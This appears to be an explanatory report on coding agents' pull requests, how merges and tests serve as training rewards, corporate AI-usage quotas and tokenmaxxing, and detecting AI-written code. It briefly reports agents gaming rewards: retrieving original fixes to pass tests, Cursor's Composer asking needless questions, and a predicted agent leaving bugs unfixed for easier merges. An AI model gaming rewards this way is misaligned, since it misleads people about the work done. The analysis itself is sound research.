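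*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. Among merged performance fixes, the account that opened the request also merged it in 81% of Codex's cases, 84% of Claude Code's and 95% of Cursor's. This never happened with Copilot or Devin in the cases where GitHub recorded who merged the request. A developer who launches Codex can discard poor work before opening a request, which keeps that failure out of the merge rate.

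Pull requests written by the same agent are merged more often when they are opened from a developer's account. In Barrak and colleagues' infrastructure data, 86.6% of Copilot's requests were merged when a developer submitted its commits, compared with 70.3% when Copilot opened the request itself. Developers may have improved the code first or submitted only the better changes, so the account alone may not explain the difference.

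The agents' tasks differ too. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers give Copilot work by assigning it an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. In Li and colleagues' data, bug fixes made up 42% of Copilot's pull requests and 27% of Codex's. Documentation, which maintainers merged readily, made up 10% of Copilot's pull requests and 21% of Codex's.

Adjusting for differences between repositories can change how agents rank by merge rate. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, Codex's raw merge rate was 90% and Claude Code's was 76%. In a statistical model that gave each repository its own baseline, Claude Code's estimated rate was 84% and Codex's was 74%. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, so the adjusted results do not establish that either agent was better.

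Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict which pull requests maintainers would merge. Given one merged and one unmerged request, it scored the merged one higher 83% of the time. Shuffling the agents' names among the requests lowered this figure by less than one percentage point, while shuffling the number of earlier requests in the repository lowered it by seven points. Which agent wrote a request may matter somewhat more than this suggests, because other features, such as whose accounts appeared on the commits, also contained clues about the agent.

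Even a fair comparison of merge rates does not measure code quality. Barrak and colleagues paired agent and human requests from the same repositories and checked them for six configuration patterns that can waste computing resources or make a system harder to maintain. Agents introduced at least one of these patterns in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%. Yet in the wider dataset, maintainers merged agents' work less often than people's within the same repository. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with as many from people and found that the agents' requests were about as likely or less likely to introduce bugs. Kraishan found that the odds of suspicious security patterns were 37% lower in agents' code than in people's.

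## Merged pull requests as a training signal

A maintainer's decision to merge a pull request can influence later models in three ways. A company can collect merged requests and train a model to imitate them. It can also give a model the original problem and score its answer against the merged change. Or it can have an agent open a real request, then reward the agent for a merge and penalize it for a rejection.

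Researchers at Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba have published detailed accounts of the first two methods. No agent maker appears to have announced that it uses merges as a direct reward, but the idea is plausible. OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, has trained a model to predict merges and proposes using it to assign rewards. Cursor already bases part of its agent's reward on how users respond to the agent's edits.

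### Merged requests as examples

*Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Clean-PR, a dataset built from public GitHub activity. The researchers discarded more than 80% of the pull requests they collected. About 38% lacked suitable changes to source code, 25% showed signs of bot activity, and maintainers had neither merged nor approved 24.5%. Some requests had several of these problems.

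| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 274,000 repositories | 16.41 million |
| After removing noise and checking the edits | 3.05 million |
| Changing at most five source files | 2.75 million |
| After format and length limits | 2.59 million |
| At most 2,000 from any repository | 2.02 million |

Each training example contains the pull request's description, any linked issue, the original code and the edits. The researchers kept an example only if applying its edits to the original code reproduced the final version exactly. The later steps cut the average number of changed files from 3.0 to 1.7 and the average length of the edits from 130 lines to 59, so the model learned mostly from small changes.

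The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on this data and then fine-tuned it to find and fix bugs. They tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. A model solves an issue if its patch, or proposed code change, passes the project's tests. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are subsets of 300 and 500 issues.

| Training | Lite | Verified |
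|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Pull requests prepared by an older method, then fine-tuning | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Clean-PR, then fine-tuning | 24.3% | 30.6% |

These scores are low by current standards. The best models had reached 80.9% on Verified by early 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). But the comparison shows that a model can learn a great deal about editing code from pull requests.

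Clean-PR's advantage over the older method does not show that selecting merged requests helped, because the older method also removed requests that maintainers had neither merged nor approved. Other differences explain at least part of the advantage. In a smaller, Python-only version, describing edits in the older format lowered the Verified score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out linked issues instead lowered it to 25.7%. Measuring the value of the merge filter would have required training a similar model on rejected requests as well.

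Models may also have memorized answers, since SWE-bench's tasks come from merged pull requests too. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes. Zhu and colleagues excluded SWE-bench's repositories, and any copies of their files, from the training data. Their model solved 25% of the test issues that most resembled its training data and 31% of those that resembled it least, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gains.

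Clean-PR's bot filter flags usernames that begin or end with "bot" or include terms such as "dependabot" or "auto". The username "Copilot" matches none of these patterns. A username filter also can't catch Codex, Cursor and Claude Code when they use a developer's account. These three agents opened 58% of the agent-written pull requests in the popular repositories of AIDev's version 4. A company that applied the same filter to recent pull requests would therefore train on a lot of agent-written code while believing it had removed the bots.

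### The merged change as an answer key

In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Duchenne and colleagues used merged changes to calculate a reward. The team, mostly at Meta, gathered about 11 million merged requests from 2015 to August 2024, before Claude Code or GitHub's coding agent existed. From these they selected bug fixes with a linked issue. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, received the issue and the relevant files and wrote a patch. A patch in the wrong format earned −1. Any other patch earned a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the merged one:

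Similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both patches

This formula compares text rather than behaviour. Suppose the merged patch contains the line `if n <= 10:`. For whole numbers, `if n < 11:` does the same thing and scores 0.86 for similarity. The line `if n >= 10:` does almost the opposite but scores 0.91. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage solutions that work equally well but look different.

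The reward still improved the model. When the researchers supplied the right files and allowed one attempt, it fixed 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% for a model fine-tuned on data built from the same requests. With 500 attempts per issue and tests to help choose among them, it reached 41.0%. The model improved less when the reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Developers can fix the same bug in many ways, so the average reward stayed close to zero.

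Later projects mostly switched to running the code. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites DeepSWE and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder as examples. Many of these systems still use merged pull requests to judge solutions, but through the tests they contain. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes software that separates a merged change into the fix and its tests. The software restores the project to its earlier state, then checks that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. An agent then tries to solve the issue, and the tests determine its reward. In *Li²SAO* (2026), the reward is 1 only if the new tests pass and the old ones still do. If the test environment fails to start, the researchers exclude the attempt instead of counting it as a failure.

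Tests from a merged request can also reject good code, because the developer wrote them for one solution. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one task, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared in the merged fix but not in the issue, so any solution that used another name would fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are also broken. A model trained on tasks like these would get no reward for some correct solutions.

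Agents can also cheat by looking up public solutions. In 4.3% of the Qwen team's training attempts, the agent retrieved material containing the solution, such as the original fix. These attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

In March 2026, METR reported how often maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed. They used GitHub's normal review tools, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

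Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Because the 68% figure comes from 47 patches, it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. METR's confidence intervals do not account for this uncertainty.

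Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the issue, so the tests had missed real faults as well as matters of taste.

The conditions differed from ordinary review. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, which human developers usually do. Maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the old human-written patches. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do.

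The study also covered only older agents, using five models that ranged from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. The study therefore can't show how large the gap between acceptance and test scores is for current agents.

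A maintainer can notice problems that tests rarely cover, such as a patch that duplicates an existing function, will be hard to maintain or adds something the project doesn't want. But tests run the code and apply the same standard every time, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had once merged. A reviewer can also miss a fault that a test would expose, as happened with Codex's change to wavesurfer.js.

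### Learning from an agent's own requests

The closest documented approach to a direct merge reward comes from OpenHands. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a model that predicts whether an agent's work will succeed. They divided users' sessions into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's message to the point where the agent declared the work finished. Only 6% had a known merge decision.

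A merge gives every segment behind a pull request the same label, even a segment whose code the agent later replaced entirely. The researchers therefore also calculated code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remained in the final merged change. It was available for 4% of segments. They also had a language model label every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user.

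The table shows how often each critic gave the higher score to the successful segment when comparing one success with one failure.

| Outcome the critic learned to predict | Outcome labels only | With the 24 features |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 64% | 58% |
| Code survival | 65% | 69% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better signal, partly because merges depend on factors such as whether a reviewer is available. Their results support this only when the critic also learned the 24 features. The team also tested each critic on the outcome it had learned to predict. A critic trained only on test results scored 48% at predicting merges, no better than guessing, which is further evidence that tests and merges measure different things.

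The team also had the critics choose the best of eight attempts at each SWE-bench task that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A random choice succeeded 57.9% of the time, and the critic trained only on merges did no better, at 57.1%. Adding the 24 features raised its success rate to 72.1%, close to the 73.8% for the critic trained on survival with the same features.

OpenHands presents the critic as a possible source of rewards but did not test it in reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned a model on segments whose code had survived completely, and that model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 46.6%.

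The Qwen team used a related signal, the replies that Alibaba's engineers sent to a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, neutral or negative, and separately recorded whether any criticism was fair. Leaving out the work that had received negative replies lowered the average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving that work slightly less weight raised the score to 44.4%, so work that a user rejects can evidently still contain useful examples.

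### What a penalty for rejection would teach

Suppose a company penalized its agent for every rejected pull request. Only about 36% of the rejections that Peralta and colleagues examined were clear failures by the agent, and a third had no visible reason. The share of penalties unrelated to a failure by the agent depends on what lay behind the unexplained rejections:

| Agent | If all unexplained rejections were failures | If they had the same mix as the explained ones | If none were failures |
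|---|---|---|---|
| All five agents | 31% | 47% | 64% |
| Codex | 17% | 26% | 52% |
| Devin | 45% | 65% | 76% |

The agent would therefore receive about a third to two thirds of its penalties for reasons other than bad code. For example, Devin might write a correct fix an hour after a developer had merged the same one. The maintainer would close Devin's pull request as a duplicate, and the penalty would make Devin less likely to write that fix in future.

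Rewards for merges would also contain errors, because they would sometimes credit the agent for reviewers' work. In the same study, reviewers had added their own commits to 16 of Copilot's 49 merged requests. These requests are less of a problem when used as examples to imitate, because the final code includes the reviewers' corrections.

Random errors would mostly slow training down. Suppose a merge earns 1 and a rejection −1, and maintainers reject all faulty changes plus a fraction q of sound ones for reasons unrelated to quality. The average reward is −1 for a faulty change and 1 − 2q for a sound one, a gap of 2(1 − q). If q is 25%, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5, but training still favours sound code.

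This reasoning fails if the agent can influence q. Suppose an issue describes three related bugs. A complete fix changes 120 lines, and maintainers merge only half of such fixes because they take so long to review. A 15-line fix for the easiest bug has an 80% chance of being merged. The average reward is 0 for the complete fix and 0.6 for the partial one, so the agent learns to leave two bugs unfixed.

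The choice of repository could have an even larger effect. Qi and colleagues found merge rates of 33% in the repositories least receptive to agents and 84% in the most receptive. The same reward would average −0.34 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. An agent that could choose its own work would earn the most reward by sending small, safe changes to lenient repositories.

Users choose which repositories most agents work in, but lenient repositories could still distort the agents' training. If an owner merges 95% of requests without checking them, careful and careless changes both receive an average reward of 0.9, and training makes both more likely. No published experiment has trained an agent on its own merges, so these effects remain predictions. However, Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions when its reward made editing riskier than asking, which suggests an agent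 could also learn to avoid difficult pull requests.

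## Company mandates and usage quotas

When developers accept a suggestion or merge an agent's pull request, this is evidence that the tool helped, partly because they could usually have written the code themselves and people tend not to use tools that don't help. From 2025, many large employers weakened this evidence by expecting, counting or rewarding AI use. Some set a usage quota, a minimum amount of use that the employer requires or rewards. Developers with a quota may accept code more to meet the quota than because the code is useful.

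### From memos to leaderboards

In a 2025 memo, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation" (Osmonbekov, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, 2026). That June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to staff that efficiency gains from AI would leave the company needing fewer employees (Fortune, 2026). Jassy's warning set no quota, but it gave employees a reason to be seen using the tools. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* describes teams that had halved in size but still had to deliver as much code, on shorter deadlines, so engineers turned to AI to keep up.

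Amazon then set a goal for over 80% of its developers to use AI weekly. Early in 2026, it began tracking staff's token use on internal leaderboards, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. A developer can presumably count towards the weekly target with a single prompt, so the target gives little reason to waste computing power, but a leaderboard has no upper limit. Some employees used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to carry out unnecessary tasks and raise their totals, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Amazon told staff that the figures would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed that managers were watching the figures anyway.

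An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 colleagues. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which works out to roughly 700 million per person. Meta also counted AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

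In *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, engineers at other companies described similar pressure. Microsoft had an internal leaderboard of token use from January 2026, and some of the people near the top were senior staff who rarely wrote code. At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed engineers their own spending and the minimum the company expected, which at one point was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Engineers could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising even though nobody is producing more useful code.

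### The retreat in 2026

Meta shut down its leaderboard in April, soon after the news site The Information reported on it. Amazon closed its own, Kirorank, in May. *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, from heise, reports that Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon said that a group of employees had created the ranking and that it had never been an official tool. The company now uses a measure, "normalised deployments", that tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

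Other companies changed their policies mainly because of cost. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, then limited employees to $1,500 a month. The limit applies to each tool separately, according to 张's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar restrictions at AT&T, Meta and Walmart by mid-June.

Microsoft followed when Jay Parikh, an executive vice president, told engineers that tokenmaxxing "is not what we are optimizing for", according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* reports that every division had a token budget as of July and that the company had switched its default internal model to a cheaper one. The same month, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in *Optimizing the frontier*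 (2026) that token efficiency was the industry's next big focus. The data company Databricks, however, still set no limit on its engineers' AI budgets in June, and its head of engineering cheerfully accepted that tokenmaxxing continued there.

On October 27, Amazon published guidance for its software engineers. In the accompanying memo, the engineer Terk Terkowitz called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures and warned that treating them as targets could raise costs and add complexity. According to the memo, if AI doesn't help with a task, engineers should regard that as "a finding, not a failing", document the reasons and discuss them with their manager.

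Amazon kept the measures, however. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) explains that the company had relied on them because long-term results arrive late and are hard to isolate. According to the memo, the measures correlate well with the outputs that matter and can be used, with care, when thinking about careers and team performance. It advises managers to look at teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption to find out why they use it so little, and at teams around the 90th to check that they are delivering correspondingly more. Tilo notes that Amazon does not say whether the figures affect formal reviews or promotions.

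Checking heavy users' output is sensible because it could expose tokenmaxxing. But the correlation between usage and productivity supports the measures less than it appears to. Productive teams may adopt new tools sooner, and a correlation found before people had a reason to inflate their token counts may not hold afterwards. Engineers who read that usage is relevant to their careers still have a reason to inflate it.

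### A quota of 200 queries a month

News reports show that people game usage measures, but not how much of the recorded use is fake. The best measurement comes from outside software development. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that gave about 5,000 employees in sales, research, technical support and administration access to a general-purpose AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant answered questions using the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files.

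Only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in its first month. On March 31, the company ordered every employee to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the quota received a warning, and repeated failures led to a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The researchers had the text and time of every query. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. These employees also tended to submit queries late in the month. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% to 8% for each of the last few workdays.

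Gong and colleagues found that 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. They counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched one the same employee had already sent that month. A language model judged whether each query concerned the employee's work, and its labels agreed closely with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. The 31% could underestimate gaming, since an employee could change one word of an old question and pass both tests. It could also overestimate gaming, because some people repeat a question hoping for a better answer, though the rush before the deadline suggests that this was not the main reason for the repeats.

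Employees complained that the quota took too much time, and in July the company halved it to 100. Headquarters announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to the new quota in July and eight more did so by December, while 15 enforced the old one for the rest of the year. These differences allowed Gong and colleagues to compare branches that had switched with those that had not, using a difference-in-differences design like the one in the study of projects that adopted Cursor. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and neither a branch's characteristics nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch.

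| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of halving the quota | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | 5.8 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | 3.1 |
| Other queries | −2.7 | 4.6 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | about +7% | about 3 points |

Total queries fell by 30% relative to the average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The fall in other queries was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 fewer queries to six more, so the lower quota may have prevented some useful work. But the number of queries with the highest relevance score rose by 11.5 per employee.

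The sales result covers just over 500 people in eight branches. It held up when the researchers left out any one branch and when they used a statistical method suited to a small number of groups. They could not tell whether sales rose because staff spent less time filling the quota, asked better questions or avoided a rush at the end of the month.

These percentages may not carry over to programmers. An office worker had to invent and type each pointless question, whereas a developer can leave an agent running on a pointless project all afternoon. Developers may also have more real uses for their tools, so they would need less pointless work to fill a quota.

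### The case for requiring use

The quota also seems to have brought many people to the assistant. The share of employees who had tried it rose from 14.8% at the end of March to 46% at the end of April and 59.1% at the end of June. Every branch received the original quota at the same time, so Gong and colleagues had no comparison group and do not treat the rise as a measured effect of the quota. Some employees would have tried a new tool anyway, but the jump came immediately after the order, and it seems unlikely that so many would have tried it that month otherwise.

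Google's DORA team accepts part of the argument for mandates. Writing for the team in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) says that adoption does not guarantee benefits but has to come before them. About 30% of developers in a DORA survey had little or no trust in AI output, and some of them may not have tried recent tools. A leaderboard can encourage them to experiment, and can also identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson who criticized Amazon's approach, similarly told Roytburg that most people don't change how they work unless they have an incentive.

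Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, went further and endorsed unlimited use. He said Meta's best engineer spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. This is one manager's impression of one exceptional engineer, so it is weak evidence for ranking everyone else.

Employers can also overcome inertia with less pressure. In the Microsoft experiment that Cui and colleagues analyzed, reminder emails led many more developers to start using Copilot. At the medical-device company, first-time use of the assistant became slightly more common when branches lowered the quota, so a demanding quota may have discouraged some people.

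Shopify started with a leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are building, which would embarrass anyone who was tokenmaxxing. The company also cuts off an employee's access when their daily spending suddenly jumps, but the employee can restore it if the jump was deliberate. Even so, Lütke complained in September 2026 about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with extra work.

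Conaway concludes that the drawbacks of token leaderboards largely outweigh the benefits. Token counts measure how much developers use AI rather than what they produce, and are easy to inflate. Competition can also lead developers to hide their best prompts from colleagues. DORA considers individual scores harmful and suggests measuring tokens by team, application or use instead.

### How a quota can distort training data

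The best-documented effect of usage targets on the data is that developers give AI tools pointless tasks. One Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they asked the AI questions the documentation would have answered faster, and prototyped features they never intended to build. Engineers at Salesforce requested whole products unrelated to their jobs. These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, so they show that some developers create junk tasks but not how common the practice is.

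The effect of such tasks on training signals is an inference, and it depends on what the company measures. Suppose developers give an agent 100 real tasks, accept its code for 70 of them and keep all of that code. To meet a quota, they then have it build 40 pointless prototypes, which they accept without reading and delete the next day. The acceptance rate rises from 70% to 79% (110/140), while the share of tasks whose code survives falls from 70% to 50% (70/140). Both measures change even though the agent is no better or worse than before.

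Developers might also accept real suggestions to meet a target if their employer measures how much code comes from AI. A token quota gives them no particular reason to do this, since rejecting an answer and asking again uses more tokens. Microsoft's dashboards included the percentage of code written by AI, according to the same engineer, who was afraid of appearing to use AI too little. A developer could raise that percentage by accepting a mediocre suggestion and repairing it instead of typing the code by hand. Amazon's normalised deployments may be harder to inflate with junk, but they could create the same temptation in code that customers depend on. None of the engineers in these reports describes accepting code for this reason, so this is also an inference.

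The evidence that usage targets lead to hurried review is only suggestive. Conaway expects developers with an incentive to maximize output to become more willing to accept poor code without a rigorous check, but offers no measurements. A developer at Meta told Gergely that careless use of AI appeared to have caused some serious incidents. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Amazon had responded to a series of outages by giving AI-assisted changes more scrutiny. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool, and Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the mistake spread so widely. Even if carelessness contributed to such incidents, it could have come from short deadlines and small teams rather than usage targets.

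A quota also removes information by discouraging people from working without AI. Suppose an assistant would help with half of a developer's tasks. Left to choose, the developer uses it for 90% of the tasks where it would help and 20% of those where it would not. When the log shows that the developer used the assistant, the chance that it was the right tool is:

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%

With a quota, the developer might use the assistant for 98% of the first group and 80% of the second. The chance is then:

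0.49 / (0.49 + 0.40) = 55%

The company would have guessed 50% without the log, so it now learns very little from seeing that somebody used the tool. Seeing that a developer chose to work by hand is still informative, but that happens on only 11% of tasks instead of 45%.

This loss is inferred from how quotas work, and no study has measured its size. The Microsoft engineer also described an example of it: always starting with the agent, even for jobs that would be much faster by hand, and then watching it fail. The inference assumes that developers know when AI helps them. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so even voluntary use is an imperfect guide to where AI helps.

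In its October guidance, Amazon asks engineers to explain where AI doesn't help. This recovers some of the missing information, though the explanations go to managers and colleagues rather than into telemetry. Spending caps may also make usage more informative, since a developer with a limited budget has a reason to save it for tasks where AI is worth the cost. But Microsoft's engineers typically spend a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a month, so a limit as high as Uber's would probably affect only the heavier users.

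### Whether the data reach a model

Junk sessions run to meet a quota can distort training only if someone trains on them. Employers that set quotas would normally buy business plans, which GitHub excludes from Copilot's training data. A bank that made its developers use Copilot every day should therefore have no direct effect on how GitHub trains the model. But GitHub's policy does not bind other vendors, or companies that train models on their own employees' work.

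GitHub ran a year of test training on Microsoft employees' interactions before its 2026 policy change, and that year may have overlapped with Microsoft's token leaderboard. GitHub has not disclosed whether the data included sessions that employees started only to raise their token totals, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, or whether it filtered them out.

One long-serving Meta engineer suspects that the leaderboard's real purpose was to collect training data. More AI use produces more records of people working with agents, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. This is speculation about motive, since the engineer acknowledged that nobody had said it aloud, and an employee had built the leaderboard. If Meta did train on the records, many of them would have been junk. Other engineers told Gergely that the people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, which was obvious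 from their prompts. Such crude junk should be fairly easy to remove, but a real suggestion that a developer accepted too quickly would be harder to filter out because it would look like any other acceptance.

Quotas can also affect the decisions of a vendor that doesn't train on business customers' data, if it uses their acceptances to judge its product. Suppose willing users accept 30% of suggestions and reluctant ones accept 15%. If a mandate brings in enough reluctant users for the two groups to see equal numbers of suggestions, the overall acceptance rate falls from 30% to 22.5% even though the assistant hasn't changed. Comparing the rates before and during the mandate would therefore be misleading. An A/B test run during the mandate would be much safer, because random assignment puts similar numbers of reluctant users in both groups. The test could still favour the wrong version if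 that version were better suited to pointless tasks, such as writing impressive prototypes that nobody intended to keep.

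## Assistant-written code as training data

A company that keeps business customers' telemetry out of its training data can still train on any code those customers publish. That code carries far less information than telemetry, and it often doesn't show whether an assistant helped write it. The effect on later models depends on how much assistant-written code there is and whether it has more or fewer flaws than the code around it. Researchers can roughly estimate the amount but know much less about the flaws.

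### From accepted code to a training file

Suppose a developer accepts a function from a completion tool, then has a coding agent write tests for it. The table shows how the function and the tests end up in a training set.

| Step | What happens | Remaining evidence of AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The code enters the developer's files | The vendors' logs identify both pieces |
| Commit | The developer or the agent saves a snapshot | Usually none for the function; perhaps a trailer for the tests |
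| Merge | The change joins the main version of the project | The pull request may show the agent's account or branch name |
| Publication | Anyone can read the repository | Whatever marks the commits and pull requests still carry |
| Collection | A company copies the repository's files | None in the files, unless a comment mentions the tool |
| Removal of duplicates | Software discards identical and very similar files | None |
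| Quality filters | Software discards files that look unhelpful | None |
| Training | The model learns to predict the remaining code | None |

A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Many projects use squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one and may drop their original messages, including any trailers.

Collecting code into training datasets removes most of the remaining evidence of who or what wrote it. The Stack, a public collection used to train several open models, has 317 million files in 30 languages and no edit history, according to a comparison by Zhu and colleagues. A company would have to go back to the repositories to find out who last changed each line. Collections of pull requests keep more of the history, though the bot filter in Clean-PR would miss many agents.

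Removing duplicates stops one popular snippet from appearing thousands of times. But deduplication software compares text, so two functions with different variable names and the same insecure database query can both stay in the training data. Quality filters typically look for signs such as extremely long lines or very little real code. Assistant-written code is usually tidy and well commented, so it should pass easily. Filtering by popularity may not help either. Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) found that training only on repositories with at least five GitHub stars made their small code model, SantaCoder, worse.

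### Why declared authorship undercounts

Marks that identify assistant-written commits are reliable where they exist. For *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), researchers searched for commits that named Claude, Cursor or Copilot as author or co-author. They checked 500 of the results by hand, and all were correct. The error in such searches comes from the assistant-written commits they miss.

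Developers can remove the marks that identify assistant-written code, and vendors can change them. Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its trailer off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human?*, 2026). VS Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three releases in a row. A new default can make an agent's activity seem to surge or collapse. In Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), Google's agent Jules opened about 27,000 public pull requests a week in late October, and Copilot's agent opened about 13,000. A month later, the counts were 9 and 170. It is more likely that the tracker stopped detecting most of these pull requests than that nearly all the agents' users left within a month, though Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real.

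Different agents also leave traces in different places. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories, for agents' own accounts, configuration files, phrases in commit messages and tags in authors' names. Searching for Claude Code's account found 28,154 commits up to late 2025. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, so the account search had found only 3.3% of them.

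OpenAI's Codex shows the opposite pattern. The AIDev dataset contains 814,522 Codex pull requests, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits, a low count they attribute to squash merges. Counting only pull requests, however, would miss 79% of the repositories where commits reveal Claude Code. Even a search that combines all these methods gives only a minimum, because nobody knows how many assistant-written commits carry no mark.

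Completions are harder still to count, since developers commit them under their own names. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines across 95 files, with no mark identifying an agent. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor replied that AI had only provided autocompletion. A count based on such marks would classify the code as human-written whether the maintainer or the contributor was right.

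Classifiers do not reliably identify agents' commits when they are unmarked. Horikawa and colleagues gathered 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories, removed the marks that identified agents' commits, and trained classifiers to detect those commits. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best classifier gave the agent's the higher score 86% of the time. But because agents had made only about 6% of the commits, just 33% of the commits it flagged came from agents.

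Most of the useful clues were in the commit messages. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. With only the code changes, the 86% figure fell to 72%. Among changes of similar size, it was 53% for Claude Code and 55% for Copilot, where guessing would give 50%. A training set made of files has no commit messages, so a company trying to remove agents' code from it would lack the best evidence. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports much better results, with a score of 97.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. However, that classifier only identified which of five agents had submitted a pull request, not whether an agent had written it.

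### How much public code AI writes

Daniotti and colleagues classified the code itself instead of relying on marks left by assistants, so they could include completions. They collected about 4,000 Python functions written by people, mostly from 2018, before capable assistants existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. They trained a classifier on these pairs. Given one human and one AI function, it rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

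They then corrected for its mistakes. If the classifier flags a share d of all functions, a share t of those that AI wrote and a share f of those that people wrote, the estimated AI share is:

AI share = (d − f) / (t − f)

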